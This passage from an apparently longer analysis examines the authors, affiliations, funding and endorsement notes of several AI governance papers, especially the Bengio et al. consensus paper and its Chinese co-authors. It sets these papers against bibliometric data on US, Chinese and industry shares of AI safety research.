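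The committee published eight broad principles in June 2019, among them fairness, privacy and "agile governance", and a set of ethical norms in September 2021. Sheehan treats both documents as high-level guidance. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which controls online content, drafted the binding rules on recommendation algorithms, on synthetic images and video, and on chatbots. The science ministry did not co-sign the first two. In October 2023, Xue and Gao were therefore advising a ministry that was not leading the country's most important work on AI regulation.

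Their influence may have extended beyond that ministry. Sheehan found that the Cyberspace Administration often brought in outside scholars to help write its drafts, and traced many provisions back to academics and think tanks. Singer and colleagues describe academics as a main channel for policy ideas in China and call Xue an important outside adviser to the State Council, the rough equivalent of the US cabinet. In Yicai Global's *China’s AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee’s Head Says*, Xue reported that more AI companies had issued internal policies based on the committee's principles, but wanted firms to do more to protect users' privacy. He was judging his own committee's work as its chair, so this is fairly weak evidence that the principles had an effect.

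A seat like this implies at least that the ministry valued the member's advice and that the member had a regular way of reaching officials. It does not make the member an official, and it is not evidence that the ministry saw the consensus paper before publication, let alone approved it. Co-author David Krueger of Cambridge served as a research director for the British government's AI task force in 2023, and presumably nobody took Krueger's name on the paper to mean that the British government endorsed it.

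The comparison with Krueger is imperfect because Chinese academics work under tighter political limits. Singer and colleagues note that university presidents are generally Communist Party officials and that research priorities stay in line with national goals. Sheehan writes that few participants in policy debates will go against the party's ideology, although the debate on AI rules was unusually open by Chinese standards. It seems fair to infer that Xue and Gao did not expect the leadership to object to the paper, but not that the leadership agreed with it.

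They had grounds for that expectation. The paper's central worry is that people could lose control of AI systems, and the committee had already called for AI to remain under human control in its 2021 norms. On 18 October 2023, six days before the paper appeared, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that asked developers to ensure AI stays under human control. The paper's demands were a bigger departure. Its call for companies and public funders to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use is more specific than anything in the committee's 2019 principles.

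Yao and Xue later moved closer to representing their country. Singer and colleagues name both men among the people who built the China AI Safety and Development Association, which a group of Chinese institutions launched in February 2025. Its founders present it as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain and elsewhere. Singer and colleagues describe its main function as representing China in international discussions of AI, and they find its leaders' claim to government support credible, though the exact relationship is unclear. The association launched 16 months after the consensus paper, so neither man had that role when he signed.

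### Earlier papers with authors in Britain and China

None of the other seven papers lists an institution in China, but most of them came from overlapping groups of Western colleagues. A few earlier projects suggest that the consensus paper was less novel for AI governance generally than it seems from these title pages.

The clearest precedent is *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, spring 2020). It examined what kept Europe and North America from working with East Asia on the subject, including mistrust and the difficulty of coordinating over long distances. Of its five authors, Zeng Yi and Peking University's Zhe Liu worked in Beijing, and the other three were at Cambridge. The China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance was also among the institutions behind the paper. In its announcement,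 Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) warned that talk of a race between AI superpowers could undermine cooperation, and that competition could lead countries to invest too little in safety.

Two people who wrote that paper also worked with the Western coalition. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had co-written the 2018 report on malicious use, and Jess Whittlestone went on to co-write both *Frontier AI Regulation* and the paper on model evaluation. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Zeng also developed their paper into a yearly workshop, which held its third meeting in December 2022, according to CSER's *The 3rd International Workshop on Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance* (2023). Some members of the coalition had therefore known possible co-authors in Beijing for years, so a lack of contacts cannot be the whole reason why no Chinese institution appears on the other title pages.

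Two other projects were looser. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, 2019), a report also available on arXiv, has eight authors, who finished it after a workshop at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. A grant from the university supported the work. In 2020 the Shanghai Institute for Science of Science published a review of AI governance in 2019, with more than 50 contributors from 44 institutions, according to a notice from CAIDG, a research centre in Singapore (*AI Governance in 2019*, 2020). That list is longer and more varied than the consensus paper's, but the contributors wrote separate articles and did not have to agree with one another. Two contributors from Singapore, for example, wrote about their own country's policies.

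Chinese and Western names had also appeared together in May 2023 on a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Chinese academics and industry leaders joined more than 100 others in signing it.

The consensus paper was new mainly in how much its authors signed jointly. The 2020 paper was about how to cooperate, and the one-sentence statement of May 2023 asked for nothing specific. In October 2023, scientists as senior as Yao and Hinton signed the same list of demands on companies and governments. The list was harder to agree on than a single sentence, and readers could hold the authors to it.

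Ó hÉigeartaigh and Zeng have kept working together, increasingly at events in China. Beijing Normal University (2025) reported that the two chaired the launch of a new international research network on AI development and governance. They also head the contributors to an AI safety report from the World Internet Conference, a forum that China hosts. Other contributors include Alibaba Cloud and the state-run China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the kinds of organisation missing from the consensus paper.

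### What had changed by May 2024

All 24 original authors, including the four in China, were still on the list when *Science* published the revised paper seven months later. One of them, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, had died that March, and his co-authors added a tribute. Trevor Darrell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, joined the list, bringing the total to 25 and the American group to seven, one more than Canada's. China's share slipped from 17 to 16 percent only because the list was one name longer.

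Some affiliations also changed. When Bengio and colleagues posted the first version in October, Frank Hutter listed the University of Freiburg. In the published paper he listed a research institute in Tübingen ahead of Freiburg, which leaves Germany's total at one. Two authors now listed RAND. Acharya had moved there from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Jan Brauner listed it after Oxford. Neither change affects the count by first-listed affiliation, since Acharya is still at a policy institute and Brauner is still at a university. The published paper thus has two authors at a body close to the US government and two who had advised a Chinese ministry, but the title page shows only the US ties.

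Neither version records who wrote which part, so it is hard to tell what the four contributed to the text. One small clue is in the later version, where Bengio and colleagues urge governments to avoid rigid laws that soon go out of date. They cite two articles there that Xue co-wrote for the journal *Chinese Public Administration*, both on "agile governance", the last of his committee's eight principles. The 95 references include nothing by Yao, Zhang or Gao. Xue may have suggested the passage, or a co-author may have added the citations as a courtesy.

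Tsinghua University published the *Science* article in English with a Chinese translation after each paragraph, and the translation differs slightly. In English, the article calls on regulators to require whistleblower protection, incident reporting, registration of the most advanced systems and monitoring of their development. The translation omits whistleblower protection and incident reporting. The English also says that governments must be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable AI, while the Chinese verb is closer to "manage". Someone who read only the Chinese would therefore have seen the three Tsinghua authors' names above milder demands than the ones they had signed. The translators also shortened many harmless passages, so the changes may reflect haste rather than caution, and anyone who also reads English can compare the two versions on the same page.

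## What title pages leave out

When Ashwin Acharya moved from the think tank IAPS to RAND, the consensus paper by Bengio and colleagues gained a tie to a body close to the US government without adding an author. IAPS's web page for the paper linked to the first posted version and named Acharya as an IAPS researcher, while RAND added the version published in *Science* to its research pages on 28 May 2024. A title page gives people's employers at one moment but leaves out their earlier jobs and most of their outside roles, and only some title pages explain how far the authors agree with the text.

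### New people and new jobs

The mix of employers can change because different people are listed as authors or because the same people change jobs. Comparing the names on the five original papers shows how much each contributed to the change.

The five papers list 152 author credits, held by 120 people. Of these people, 98 appear on only one paper. The other 22 appear on two, three or four papers and hold 54 of the credits, more than a third. Gillian Hadfield, like Brundage and Avin, appears on four papers.

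The table divides each later paper's authors into those who were on an earlier list and those who were not. It compares the 2020 report with the 2018 one, and the other three papers with the 2020 report.

| Paper | Returning authors | Returning authors at a developer, earlier and now | Other authors at a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2020 | 10 of 59 | 1, then 2 | 13 of 49 |
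| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | 7 of 24 | 4, then 4 | 3 of 17 |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2023 | 4 of 24 | 1, then 0 | 0 of 20 |
| Sastry and colleagues, 2024 | 10 of 19 | 4, then 3 | 2 of 9 |

Ten of the 26 people listed on the 2018 paper were also listed on the 2020 paper, and four of the ten had changed employers. Brundage had moved from Oxford to OpenAI, Helen Toner from Open Philanthropy to CSET, Carrick Flynn from Oxford to CSET, and Peter Eckersley from EFF to the Partnership on AI.

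These moves explain little of the rise in the developers' share. If all ten had stayed where they were, developers would have had 14 of the 59 authors instead of 15, or 24 percent instead of 25. Nearly all of the rise from 12 percent came from the 49 new authors, 13 of whom worked for OpenAI or Google. The moves did not change the universities' total, because Toner's arrival at Georgetown offset Brundage's departure from Oxford.

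Authors' job moves have more effect on which organisations are named. EFF and Open Philanthropy are both missing from the 2020 author list, although the author each had in 2018 is still on it. The security firm Endgame is missing too, and neither of its two 2018 authors returned. Endgame may have lost interest, but EFF and Open Philanthropy may only have lost an employee.

Some apparent newcomers had also changed jobs. Brundage and colleagues listed Michael Page under the Centre for Effective Altruism, a non-profit, among the participants in the 2017 Oxford workshop. When their report came out a year later, Page was one of its three OpenAI authors. Amanda Askell attended from the same centre, was not an author in 2018, and appears in 2020 as a new author from OpenAI. So the table probably understates how much of the developers' growth came from people who already knew the group and then joined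 a company.

*Frontier AI Regulation* has 24 authors, seven of whom were also on the 2020 list. Three of the seven had changed employers: Jade Leung from Oxford to OpenAI, Sara Hooker from Google to Cohere For AI, and Markus Anderljung from Oxford to GovAI, which was formerly part of Oxford. Four of the seven returning authors worked for a developer, compared with three of the 17 new ones. Eight of the new authors worked for policy institutes. The paper's large policy-institute share therefore came mainly from whom the group invited, and Anderljung's change of employer added one more.

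Job moves had a larger effect on the 2024 paper about computing power. Ten of its 19 authors were also on the 2020 list, and two of those ten, Anderljung and Emma Bluemke, had moved from Oxford to GovAI. If both still counted as Oxford authors, the policy institutes' share would fall from 26 to 16 percent and the universities' share would rise from 47 to 58 percent. Much of the apparent shift from universities to policy institutes between 2020 and 2024 therefore comes from two people changing jobs.

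The consensus paper had only four authors from the 2020 list: Bengio, Hadfield, Tegan Maharaj and David Krueger. Maharaj and Krueger had left Mila in Montreal for Toronto and Cambridge, respectively, so both were university authors before and after. The other 20 authors were new to this set of papers. The lack of company employees is therefore due much more to a different choice of people than to people leaving companies.

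Title pages also understate how many people stayed involved. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues thanked Heather Roff, Rebecca Crootof and Ben Garfinkel, who had all co-written the 2018 report, for comments on drafts. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thanked eight people who had co-written one or both of the earlier reports. They also thanked Lennart Heim, Julian Hazell and Richard Ngo, who had not been authors before but joined the author list of the computing-power paper seven months later.

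### "No participation from industry"

A commenter who identified as a co-author of the consensus paper by Bengio and colleagues wrote, under a forum post about its first version, that the paper had "no participation from industry". The title page seems to support this, since no author lists a company affiliation. The October 2023 version has no declaration of interests to check the claim against.

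In the *Science* version, Bengio and colleagues declare company ties for seven of the 25 authors. One of the seven, Trevor Darrell, co-founded the start-up Prompt AI and was not yet on the author list in October 2023. The other six were among the 24 people listed then.

| Kind of tie | Authors on the October 2023 list |
|---|---|
| Employee of an AI developer at the time | None declared |
| Adviser to an AI developer | Gillian Hadfield (OpenAI, 2018 to 2023), Jeff Clune (Google DeepMind) |
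| Senior role at another company | Shai Shalev-Shwartz (Mobileye), Pieter Abbeel (Covariant and AIX Ventures), Dawn Song (Oasis Labs) |
| Employee of an AI developer later | Anca Dragan (Google DeepMind) |

The claim holds if "industry" means the staff of companies that build general-purpose models. Dragan joined Google DeepMind only after the paper was written, so that job doesn't make it a company paper.

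The advisers' roles are harder to date. According to the declaration, Hadfield was a senior policy adviser to OpenAI until an unspecified month in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* still listed OpenAI beside Hadfield's name in July, so the role ended less than four months before the consensus paper appeared, or possibly after it. Clune was advising Google DeepMind by the time of the *Science* version and may or may not have been doing so in October. So at least one author had advised a leading developer very recently, and the title page did not show it.

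The claim is wrong if "industry" includes other technology companies. Shalev-Shwartz is the chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, but the title page lists him only under the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Abbeel co-founded the robotics company Covariant and is an investment partner at a venture capital firm, and Song is president of Oasis Labs, a data-privacy company. The title page lists both only under Berkeley.

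These ties should probably worry a reader less than a job at OpenAI or Google would. The paper's most expensive demands fall on major technology companies and developers of the most powerful models, categories that don't obviously include Mobileye or a robotics start-up. Bengio and colleagues also ask regulators to spare "small and predictable AI models" from undue bureaucracy. Smaller companies would welcome that, although the stated purpose is to protect low-risk uses and academic research. An investor in AI start-ups could gain from rules that mainly burden the largest firms, but could lose if one of the start-ups grew large enough to be covered by them.

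The co-author most likely meant that nobody signed as an employee of a leading AI company. That is true, and it distinguishes the paper from the other coalition preprints, but it is a narrower claim than the one in the comment. Past jobs also complicate it slightly. Ya-Qin Zhang had been president of Baidu, and Geoffrey Hinton had left Google in May 2023, five months before the paper appeared. Neither is among the seven authors with declared company ties.

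The consensus paper's hidden ties are known because its journal asks authors to declare them, so it would be unfair to conclude that the paper had unusually many. University authors on the other papers would probably declare outside roles too if asked, in which case the developers' shares counted from those title pages are minimums.

### Ties to governments

The declaration in *Science* also covers public roles, including Krueger's role in the British government's AI task force in 2023. Krueger joined the board of the Center for AI Policy, a non-profit, in 2024. Hadfield had been on RAND's Technology Advisory Group since 2023 and on a Partnership on AI steering committee since 2022.

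Krueger's post makes him a government-adjacent author in 2023. Xue and Gao also count, because they sat on the Chinese science ministry's expert committee. That makes three of the 24 authors in October 2023, or 13 percent, though the title page shows none. By May 2024, Acharya and Jan Brauner listed RAND, which brings the total to five of 25 if Krueger's 2023 role still counts. A looser definition would add a sixth, Hadfield, who advises RAND but does not work there.

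Bengio is also a borderline case. In his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), he traces the series, which he chairs, to a mandate from world leaders at the Bletchley Park summit. The previous edition has a number in a British government department's research series. Bengio is not a government official, but leading a report at governments' request involves closer dealings with ministries than the affiliation "Université de Montréal" suggests.

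These roles do not all raise the same concern. A company employee who helps write rules for that company has a fairly clear conflict of interest. Someone who has worked in a government task force may favour giving governments more expertise and authority, as the consensus paper does, but may also know better than most what governments lack. One reason to disclose such roles is therefore that they can make an author more credible. Krueger's experience in the British task force would have given some readers a reason to take the paper's advice to governments more seriously, but the first version did not mention it.

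### What an author agrees to

The notes warning that authorship does not mean full endorsement became broader over time.

Brundage and colleagues noted in their 2018 report that workshop participants did not necessarily endorse all the findings. Their only caveat about themselves was that "many disagreements between the co-authors" remained, which they said should not delay action on the recommendations. They also accepted responsibility for any remaining errors. The report therefore presents its recommendations as the joint view of its 26 co-authors, although they disagreed about other things.

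"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) lists 59 authors but states that, except for the five corresponding authors, being listed does not imply endorsement of every aspect of the report. Two of the five worked at OpenAI, two at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and one at Mila. None of them worked at Google, CNAS, RAND or Intel, so the title page shows that people at those organisations contributed, but not that they agreed with any particular recommendation.

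Anderljung and colleagues dropped the 2020 note's exception for corresponding authors. They state that, given the size of the group, being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim, and this applies to all 24 authors, including the two corresponding ones. It does not imply endorsement by their employers either, a point the 2020 note does not address. Sastry and colleagues use nearly the same terms for all 19 of their authors, so strictly speaking, neither paper identifies anyone who accepts every claim in it.

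Without such a note, an 80-page paper with a dozen policy options would have few authors, because each would have to accept every sentence, and the text would probably be blander. The notes also let a company employee contribute expertise without asking the company to approve the conclusions. But because people can sign without accepting everything, a long author list is weaker evidence of agreement, and the 59 names under the 2020 note may represent less agreement on the recommendations than ten names on a paper without one.

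The October 2023 consensus paper has no such note, and its abstract calls it a "consensus paper", so the usual assumption applies that all 24 authors accept the text. Full agreement was also easier to reach because the paper is only seven pages long, including references. *Frontier AI Regulation* also has 24 authors, but its author list is evidence of much less agreement. The assumption covers the four authors in China as much as the others, which is a better reason to take their signatures seriously than their share of the list.

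The living authors on the *Science* list may not have approved the exact wording the journal printed. In a forum discussion of the article by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, someone involved in the decision to keep a co-author (presumably the late Daniel Kahneman) on the list said that doing so was probably standard practice, especially because the other authors had not had another round of approval for the final edits either. The commenter was working from memory ("if I remember right"), and final edits to a journal article are often small. Still, the living authors' agreement with the October 2023 version is probably safer to rely on.

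Later reports differ on whether they claim to represent a shared view. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any individual writer or adviser, of the governments that supported it, or even of Bengio as chair, although he has ultimate responsibility for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead sets out to summarise what AI researchers around the world agree on. It deals with research priorities, on which people with different views about regulation can more easily agree.

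### The order of the names

Three of the five papers list their authors by contribution, the 2018 report strictly and the 2020 report and 2024 paper roughly, so the order gives information that a head count misses. OpenAI's three authors in 2018 came third, 23rd and last of 26, so two of them apparently did less than almost anyone else on the list. Eckersley, the only author from EFF, a digital-rights group, came fifth, so EFF had a bigger part in that report than its 4 percent of the names implies. In the 2020 report, Eckersley, by then at the Partnership on AI, came 25th of 59.

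The developers' rise looks steeper among the first ten authors on each list, who did most of the work. Developers employed one of the ten in 2018, three in 2020 and four in 2024, while universities employed five, five and three. The measure is rough because ten names are more than half of the 2024 list but only a sixth of the 2020 one. It also depends heavily on one job move, which hardly affected the overall shares. If Brundage had stayed at Oxford, developers would have employed one, two and three of the first ten.

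Author order is less informative on *Frontier AI Regulation*. Anderljung, who was last of the 59 authors in 2020, comes first of the 24 in 2023, partly because the six leading authors are listed alphabetically. The symbols beside those six names are more useful, and credit only Anderljung, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe with writing and research. Leung and O'Keefe both worked at OpenAI, so the company employed two of the three leading authors credited with writing, but an eighth of all the authors. Some of the other 18 also wrote, since the general note lists writing among the possible contributions, but it does not identify them.

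The consensus paper does not explain the order of its author list. The only note on the list marks equal contribution by the last two people named, Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann. In computer science, such a note often appears at the front of the list, beside the names of those who shared the main work. Its place at the end suggests that Brauner and Mindermann did much of the drafting and organising and put better-known people ahead of themselves. If so, the people listed first may have written little of the text, though they had agreed to it.

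### Who paid for the work

Funding acknowledgements can reveal an interested organisation that employs none of the authors. The clearest case is the 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues, who acknowledge a grant from the Future of Life Institute. The institute is not on the title page, but it paid for part of the work, and the workshop list includes Victoria Krakovna, who gave both DeepMind and the institute as affiliations. The institute's website later published Jessica Cussins's guide to the report, which readers could easily have taken as a sign of independent interest in the findings. The acknowledgement doesn't state the amount or purpose of the grant, so it cannot show whether the institute influenced the text.

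Open Philanthropy has an author on the 2018 title page, but the acknowledgements do not name it as a funder.

The acknowledgements in the 2020 report and in *Frontier AI Regulation* thank many people for comments but name no funder. Most of the authors presumably worked on these papers as part of their jobs, so their employers paid for their time. For a company employee, the affiliation therefore in effect identifies the funder. Funding is easier to miss for contractors such as Yonadav Shavit, whose affiliation on *Frontier AI Regulation* is Harvard.

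The October 2023 consensus paper has no funding statement either, but its title page lists Bengio and Clune as Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, research posts that the Canadian government funds through the research organisation CIFAR. This money supports a researcher's work in general and comes with no obvious stake in a particular policy paper. The title page therefore shows Canadian government support for two authors but leaves out Krueger's work for the British government and the two seats on the Chinese ministry's committee.

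## Publication data for the wider field

A few well-known papers can easily differ from the research around them. The large bibliometric studies, which analyse publications, authors and citations statistically, do not cover AI governance preprints as such. A comparison therefore has to use studies of AI safety, AI ethics and AI research as a whole. Most of these also measure something different from the author shares given above.

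### Counting articles and counting authors

Bibliometric studies usually credit an article to a country or company if at least one of its authors works there. The title-page shares instead give the proportion of authors from each country or company. The two methods give very different results for the eight title pages.

| | Papers with at least one such author | Share of all authors |
|---|---|---|
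| Author at an AI developer | 7 of 8 (88%) | 48 of 209 (23%) |
| Author based in China | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 4 of 209 (2%) |

Long author lists cause much of the gap. Suppose that 10 percent of the researchers in a field work for companies and that authors team up at random. A paper with *n* authors then includes at least one company researcher with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 34 percent for four authors and 92 percent for 24. Colleagues often write together, so the true effect is probably smaller. Still, a field can seem to become more corporate or more international just because its author lists get longer.

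Counting authors instead of papers can reverse a ranking. In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) analysed 692 papers on bias in AI. British institutions appear on 79 of them and Chinese institutions on 60, but China had 241 authors and Britain 183, because the Chinese teams were larger.

The two kinds of share can be compared safely in one case. If a country has a small share of a field's articles but a large share of the names on these preprints, it is overrepresented on the preprints, because researchers from a country that appears on 4 percent of articles cannot make up more than 4 percent of the average author list.

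### American and Chinese shares of AI safety research

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown's CSET, tracks English-language articles on several AI topics in its online Research Almanac. For AI safety between 2019 and 2024, it counts 11,829 articles with at least one author at an American organisation (21 percent) and 6,772 with at least one in China (12 percent). Over that period, output grew by 66 percent in the United States and 365 percent in China.

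ETO uses a computer model to identify articles about safety. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the underlying database, staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand and used them to develop the model. About 73 percent of the articles the model selects are about safety, and it finds about 80 percent of all safety articles. When a second person labelled some of the same articles, the two labellers agreed 75 percent of the time, so people also find it hard to decide which articles count.

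The American share fell from 40 percent in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* to 30 percent in its next release, *Still a drop in the bucket*. The table converts these percentages into approximate numbers of articles.

| Years covered | Safety articles | With a US-based author | With a China-based author | US articles per Chinese article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 30,000 | 12,000 (40%) | 3,600 (12%) | 3.3 |
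| 2018–2023 | 45,000 | 13,500 (30%) | 5,400 (12%) | 2.5 |
| 2019–2024 | 56,000 | 11,829 (21%) | 6,772 (12%) | 1.7 |

The number of American articles hardly changed, while the total nearly doubled. Some of the added articles came from countries where research grew quickly, such as India, whose output rose almost sixteenfold between 2019 and 2024. Others may have no known country. ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac explains that articles without affiliation data stay in the overall total but may not count toward any country, which lowers every country's share.

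Many of the safety articles in the latest release seem to have no recorded country. The ten leading countries account for at most 56 percent of the articles, and smaller countries are unlikely to have produced all the rest. If a third of the articles had no recorded country, the American share of the remaining articles would be over 30 percent.

In October 2025, ETO also rebuilt its records of where authors work and dropped the commercial database Web of Science, which removed about 7 percent of publications. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* warns that some counts fell because countries and affiliations were corrected. These changes probably explain why the American count dropped by about 1,700 between the last two releases. Replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the count, because American output was growing. ETO does not discuss the safety figures specifically, and the earlier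 fall from 40 to 30 percent came before the rebuild.

So the fall from 40 to 21 percent does not mean that American safety research shrank. The ratio in the last column is a better guide because it does not depend on the total. It fell by nearly half. Corrected affiliations may account for part of that fall, but the two growth rates suggest that China really was catching up.

One of the eight papers has an author in China, which is close to ETO's 12 percent, but the match is luck, since the share would be one in five with only the original five papers. The absence of authors in China from the other seven papers is not surprising in itself, because seven articles picked at random from ETO's collection would have none about 41 percent of the time. The absence is notable because these seven papers have 26 authors on average and therefore many more chances to include one.

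The mismatch is clearest for other countries. Only 4 percent of ETO's safety articles list an author in Britain, but half of the 2018 report's authors were based there. Missing country data lowers the 4 percent figure, but surely not by enough to explain the difference. Germany and India each have about as many safety articles as Britain, yet the eight title pages list one author in Germany and none in India. These papers came from a British and North American network much narrower than the field.

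The three Tsinghua authors on the consensus paper seem less surprising given ETO's data. In that data, Tsinghua has more safety articles than any other Chinese organisation and more highly cited ones than any other organisation in the world, with 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126. These counts cover the whole university, though, and don't show how much the three authors themselves had published on safety.

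China's share of all safety research is probably higher than 12 percent, because the Almanac leaves out articles without an English title or abstract. Its share of AI research in general is certainly higher. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) used fractional counting and put China at nearly 36 percent of AI publications in 2025, with the United States and the European Union together below 25 percent. Seven long author lists with no Chinese institution are very unusual compared with AI research as a whole.

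### Papers with authors in both countries

Joint work between American and Chinese institutions is uncommon even in technical AI research. In *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, Knight used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to look for joint papers at one of the largest machine-learning conferences and found 141, or 2.7 percent. The 2024 conference had 134 out of 4,497 (3.0 percent), and the differences in number and share are too small to show a trend.

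Studies covering longer periods do show the United States and China moving apart, although they date the split differently. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 and report that international collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021, before a period of "strategic bifurcation". Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, argue that the two countries had been moving apart for much longer. They compared the links between countries with what chance would produce, and found that the United States and China had long formed separate poles. For 2017 to 2021, they found significant research ties between the United States and 46 countries, and between China and 17.

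These findings are compatible because the United States and China publish so much that they would have a great many joint papers by chance alone. Their joint papers can increase every year and still fall short of that number. An older ETO note describes this kind of situation, in which joint AI articles rose by only 3 percent but each country was still the other's largest research partner.

Data on other technologies also show a decline in research collaboration between the US and China. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by the Australian think tank ASPI, covers 74 technologies and places the turning point in 2019. Using the same data, Kan and Meghjani report in *US-China tension fuels decoupling in tech research, study shows* that a quarter of China's collaborations involve American researchers, down from over half ten years earlier. Part of that drop could reflect new Chinese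 partnerships with other countries, but ASPI also found that the volume of joint work with Americans fell.

The consensus paper therefore appeared after joint research had begun to decline, and its combination of authors was rarer than the one-in-eight figure suggests. Research on bias in AI may be a closer comparison than NeurIPS, since it concerns how AI ought to behave. Of the 692 papers that Shrestha and colleagues analysed, 13 had authors in both the United States and China, compared with 29 for the United States and Britain. China's share of contributions was 19.1 percent in work on bias in language models but 1.5 percent in general fairness research, where researchers propose definitions of fairness for others to use. The title pages fit this pattern, with few Chinese institutions on papers that try to set norms.

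### How much AI research involves companies

The share of AI research attributed to companies depends heavily on the counting rule. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) covers papers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. About 28 percent of the papers had at least one industry author, but fewer than 3 percent had only industry authors.

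Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, used a language model to sort papers from 2021 to 2025 in arXiv's artificial intelligence category by the authors' employers. Among the papers the model could classify, 38 percent had at least one industry author in 2021 and 35 percent did in 2025. The model could not classify about a third of all papers. Maganur and Kejriwal checked samples of these by hand and found that about 70 percent were purely academic in 2021 and 62 percent in 2025. When the unclassified papers are included, the estimated industry share is almost unchanged, at roughly 35 percent in 2021 and 36 percent in 2025.

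Conference data suggest that company involvement rose in the late 2010s and then levelled off or fell. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) found that joint papers between companies and universities at two large conferences grew from about 2017, peaked around 2020 and then declined.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the industry-funded share of papers at top AI conferences also fell, from 11 percent in 2020 to 9 percent in 2022. It warns that companies may be moving to cheaper and faster ways of publishing, in which case part of the decline would reflect a change in where they publish.

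The developers' share on most of the original title pages also rose and then levelled off, but the match is loose because it depends so much on one company, OpenAI. The levels are harder to compare. Seven of the eight papers have a developer author, compared with 35 to 38 percent on arXiv, but long author lists could produce most of that difference.

There is better evidence that the coalition preprints differ from the wider field in how often the two sectors write together. Maganur and Kejriwal calculated how many joint papers there would be if authors teamed up at random, allowing for the length of each author list, and found that the actual number was well below that. This is a demanding standard, since people mostly write with colleagues at their own institution. Seven of the eight coalition preprints combined university and developer staff. Their organisers were assembling a group from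 different institutions, which ordinary research teams have no particular reason to do.

### Leading a paper or appearing on it

A tracker of AI safety research, published online in 2026, shows how much results depend on whether a study counts every institution on a paper or only the lead institution. Its makers used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at three machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 onward. The model classed 2,328 (4.2 percent) as safety papers. The makers then searched the full texts for a set list of safety organisations and funders.

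Google DeepMind led 42 of these papers, which put it third behind MATS (48), a training programme for safety researchers, and Mila (46). It had an author on 107 papers, well ahead of OpenAI (74) and Anthropic (51). The ranking by papers led suggests that training programmes and universities dominated the field, while the ranking by papers with at least one author from the institution suggests that the large companies did.

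The lead counts somewhat favor non-corporate institutions, as the tracker's makers acknowledge. They counted a company as the lead only if it had led the work, but they sometimes counted Mila, for example, as the lead on a paper that one of its members had only co-written or mentored. They also estimate that they missed about 10 percent of affiliations.

Other studies found the same gap with different methods. Yamauchi and Katsurai identified 1,919 joint papers by companies and universities, and in most years about 80 percent of them had an academic first author. In general fairness research, Shrestha and colleagues found that Google had the largest share among leading institutions, 18.6 percent, when they counted all authors. When they counted only first authors, Google's share fell to 9.6 percent, behind Carnegie Mellon's and Cornell's.

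In the wider field, company researchers mostly join papers that academics lead. On *Frontier AI Regulation* and the 2024 paper about computing power, however, AI developers had a larger share of the leading authors than of the full list. The subject may explain some of this difference. University researchers can study bias in a published model without a company's help, but they know much less about how a company tests or trains its unreleased models.

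The tracker also covers funding, which the title pages mostly don't show. Authors credited Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, which is only about 5 percent of the total but more than the 107 on which Google DeepMind had an author. The next most common philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, was credited in 10. Open Philanthropy appears on only one of the eight title pages, as an employer in 2018, so affiliations alone greatly understate its place in the field. A credit, however, can mean anything from a small grant to years of salary.

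The organisations on the tracker's list are contributing to a smaller share of safety papers as the field grows. They contributed to five of the nine papers in 2019, and to 150 of the 954 that the tracker's makers could check for 2026. This is another reason not to treat a small circle of recurring authors as typical of safety research.

### Why governance preprints are mostly missing

Policy papers are scarce in all of these collections. The tracker's makers placed only 26 of their 2,328 safety papers, about 1 percent, under policy and governance. This low share reflects the focus of machine-learning conferences, which is mainly on technical results, more than how much people write on policy. A 75-page report with recommendations for governments would be an odd submission to one of these conferences.

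ETO's collection includes arXiv, so coalition preprints can enter it, but its definition of safety research excludes many of them. Under ETO's guidelines, public policy research is "less likely to meet this definition", and research agendas do not normally count. Governance work that directly affects how an AI system behaves can still qualify. The language filter does not affect these eight papers, which are all in English, but it removes Chinese-language work on governance, such as the two articles by Xue Lan that the consensus paper cites. ETO's figures therefore omit most papers of the kind the coalition writes and an unknown amount of Chinese scholars' work on the same questions.

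*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) mostly covers technical work, despite its title. It defines governance research as work on the safety and reliability of AI, both before and after release. The study collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. It used keywords and a language model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 academic and 383 corporate.

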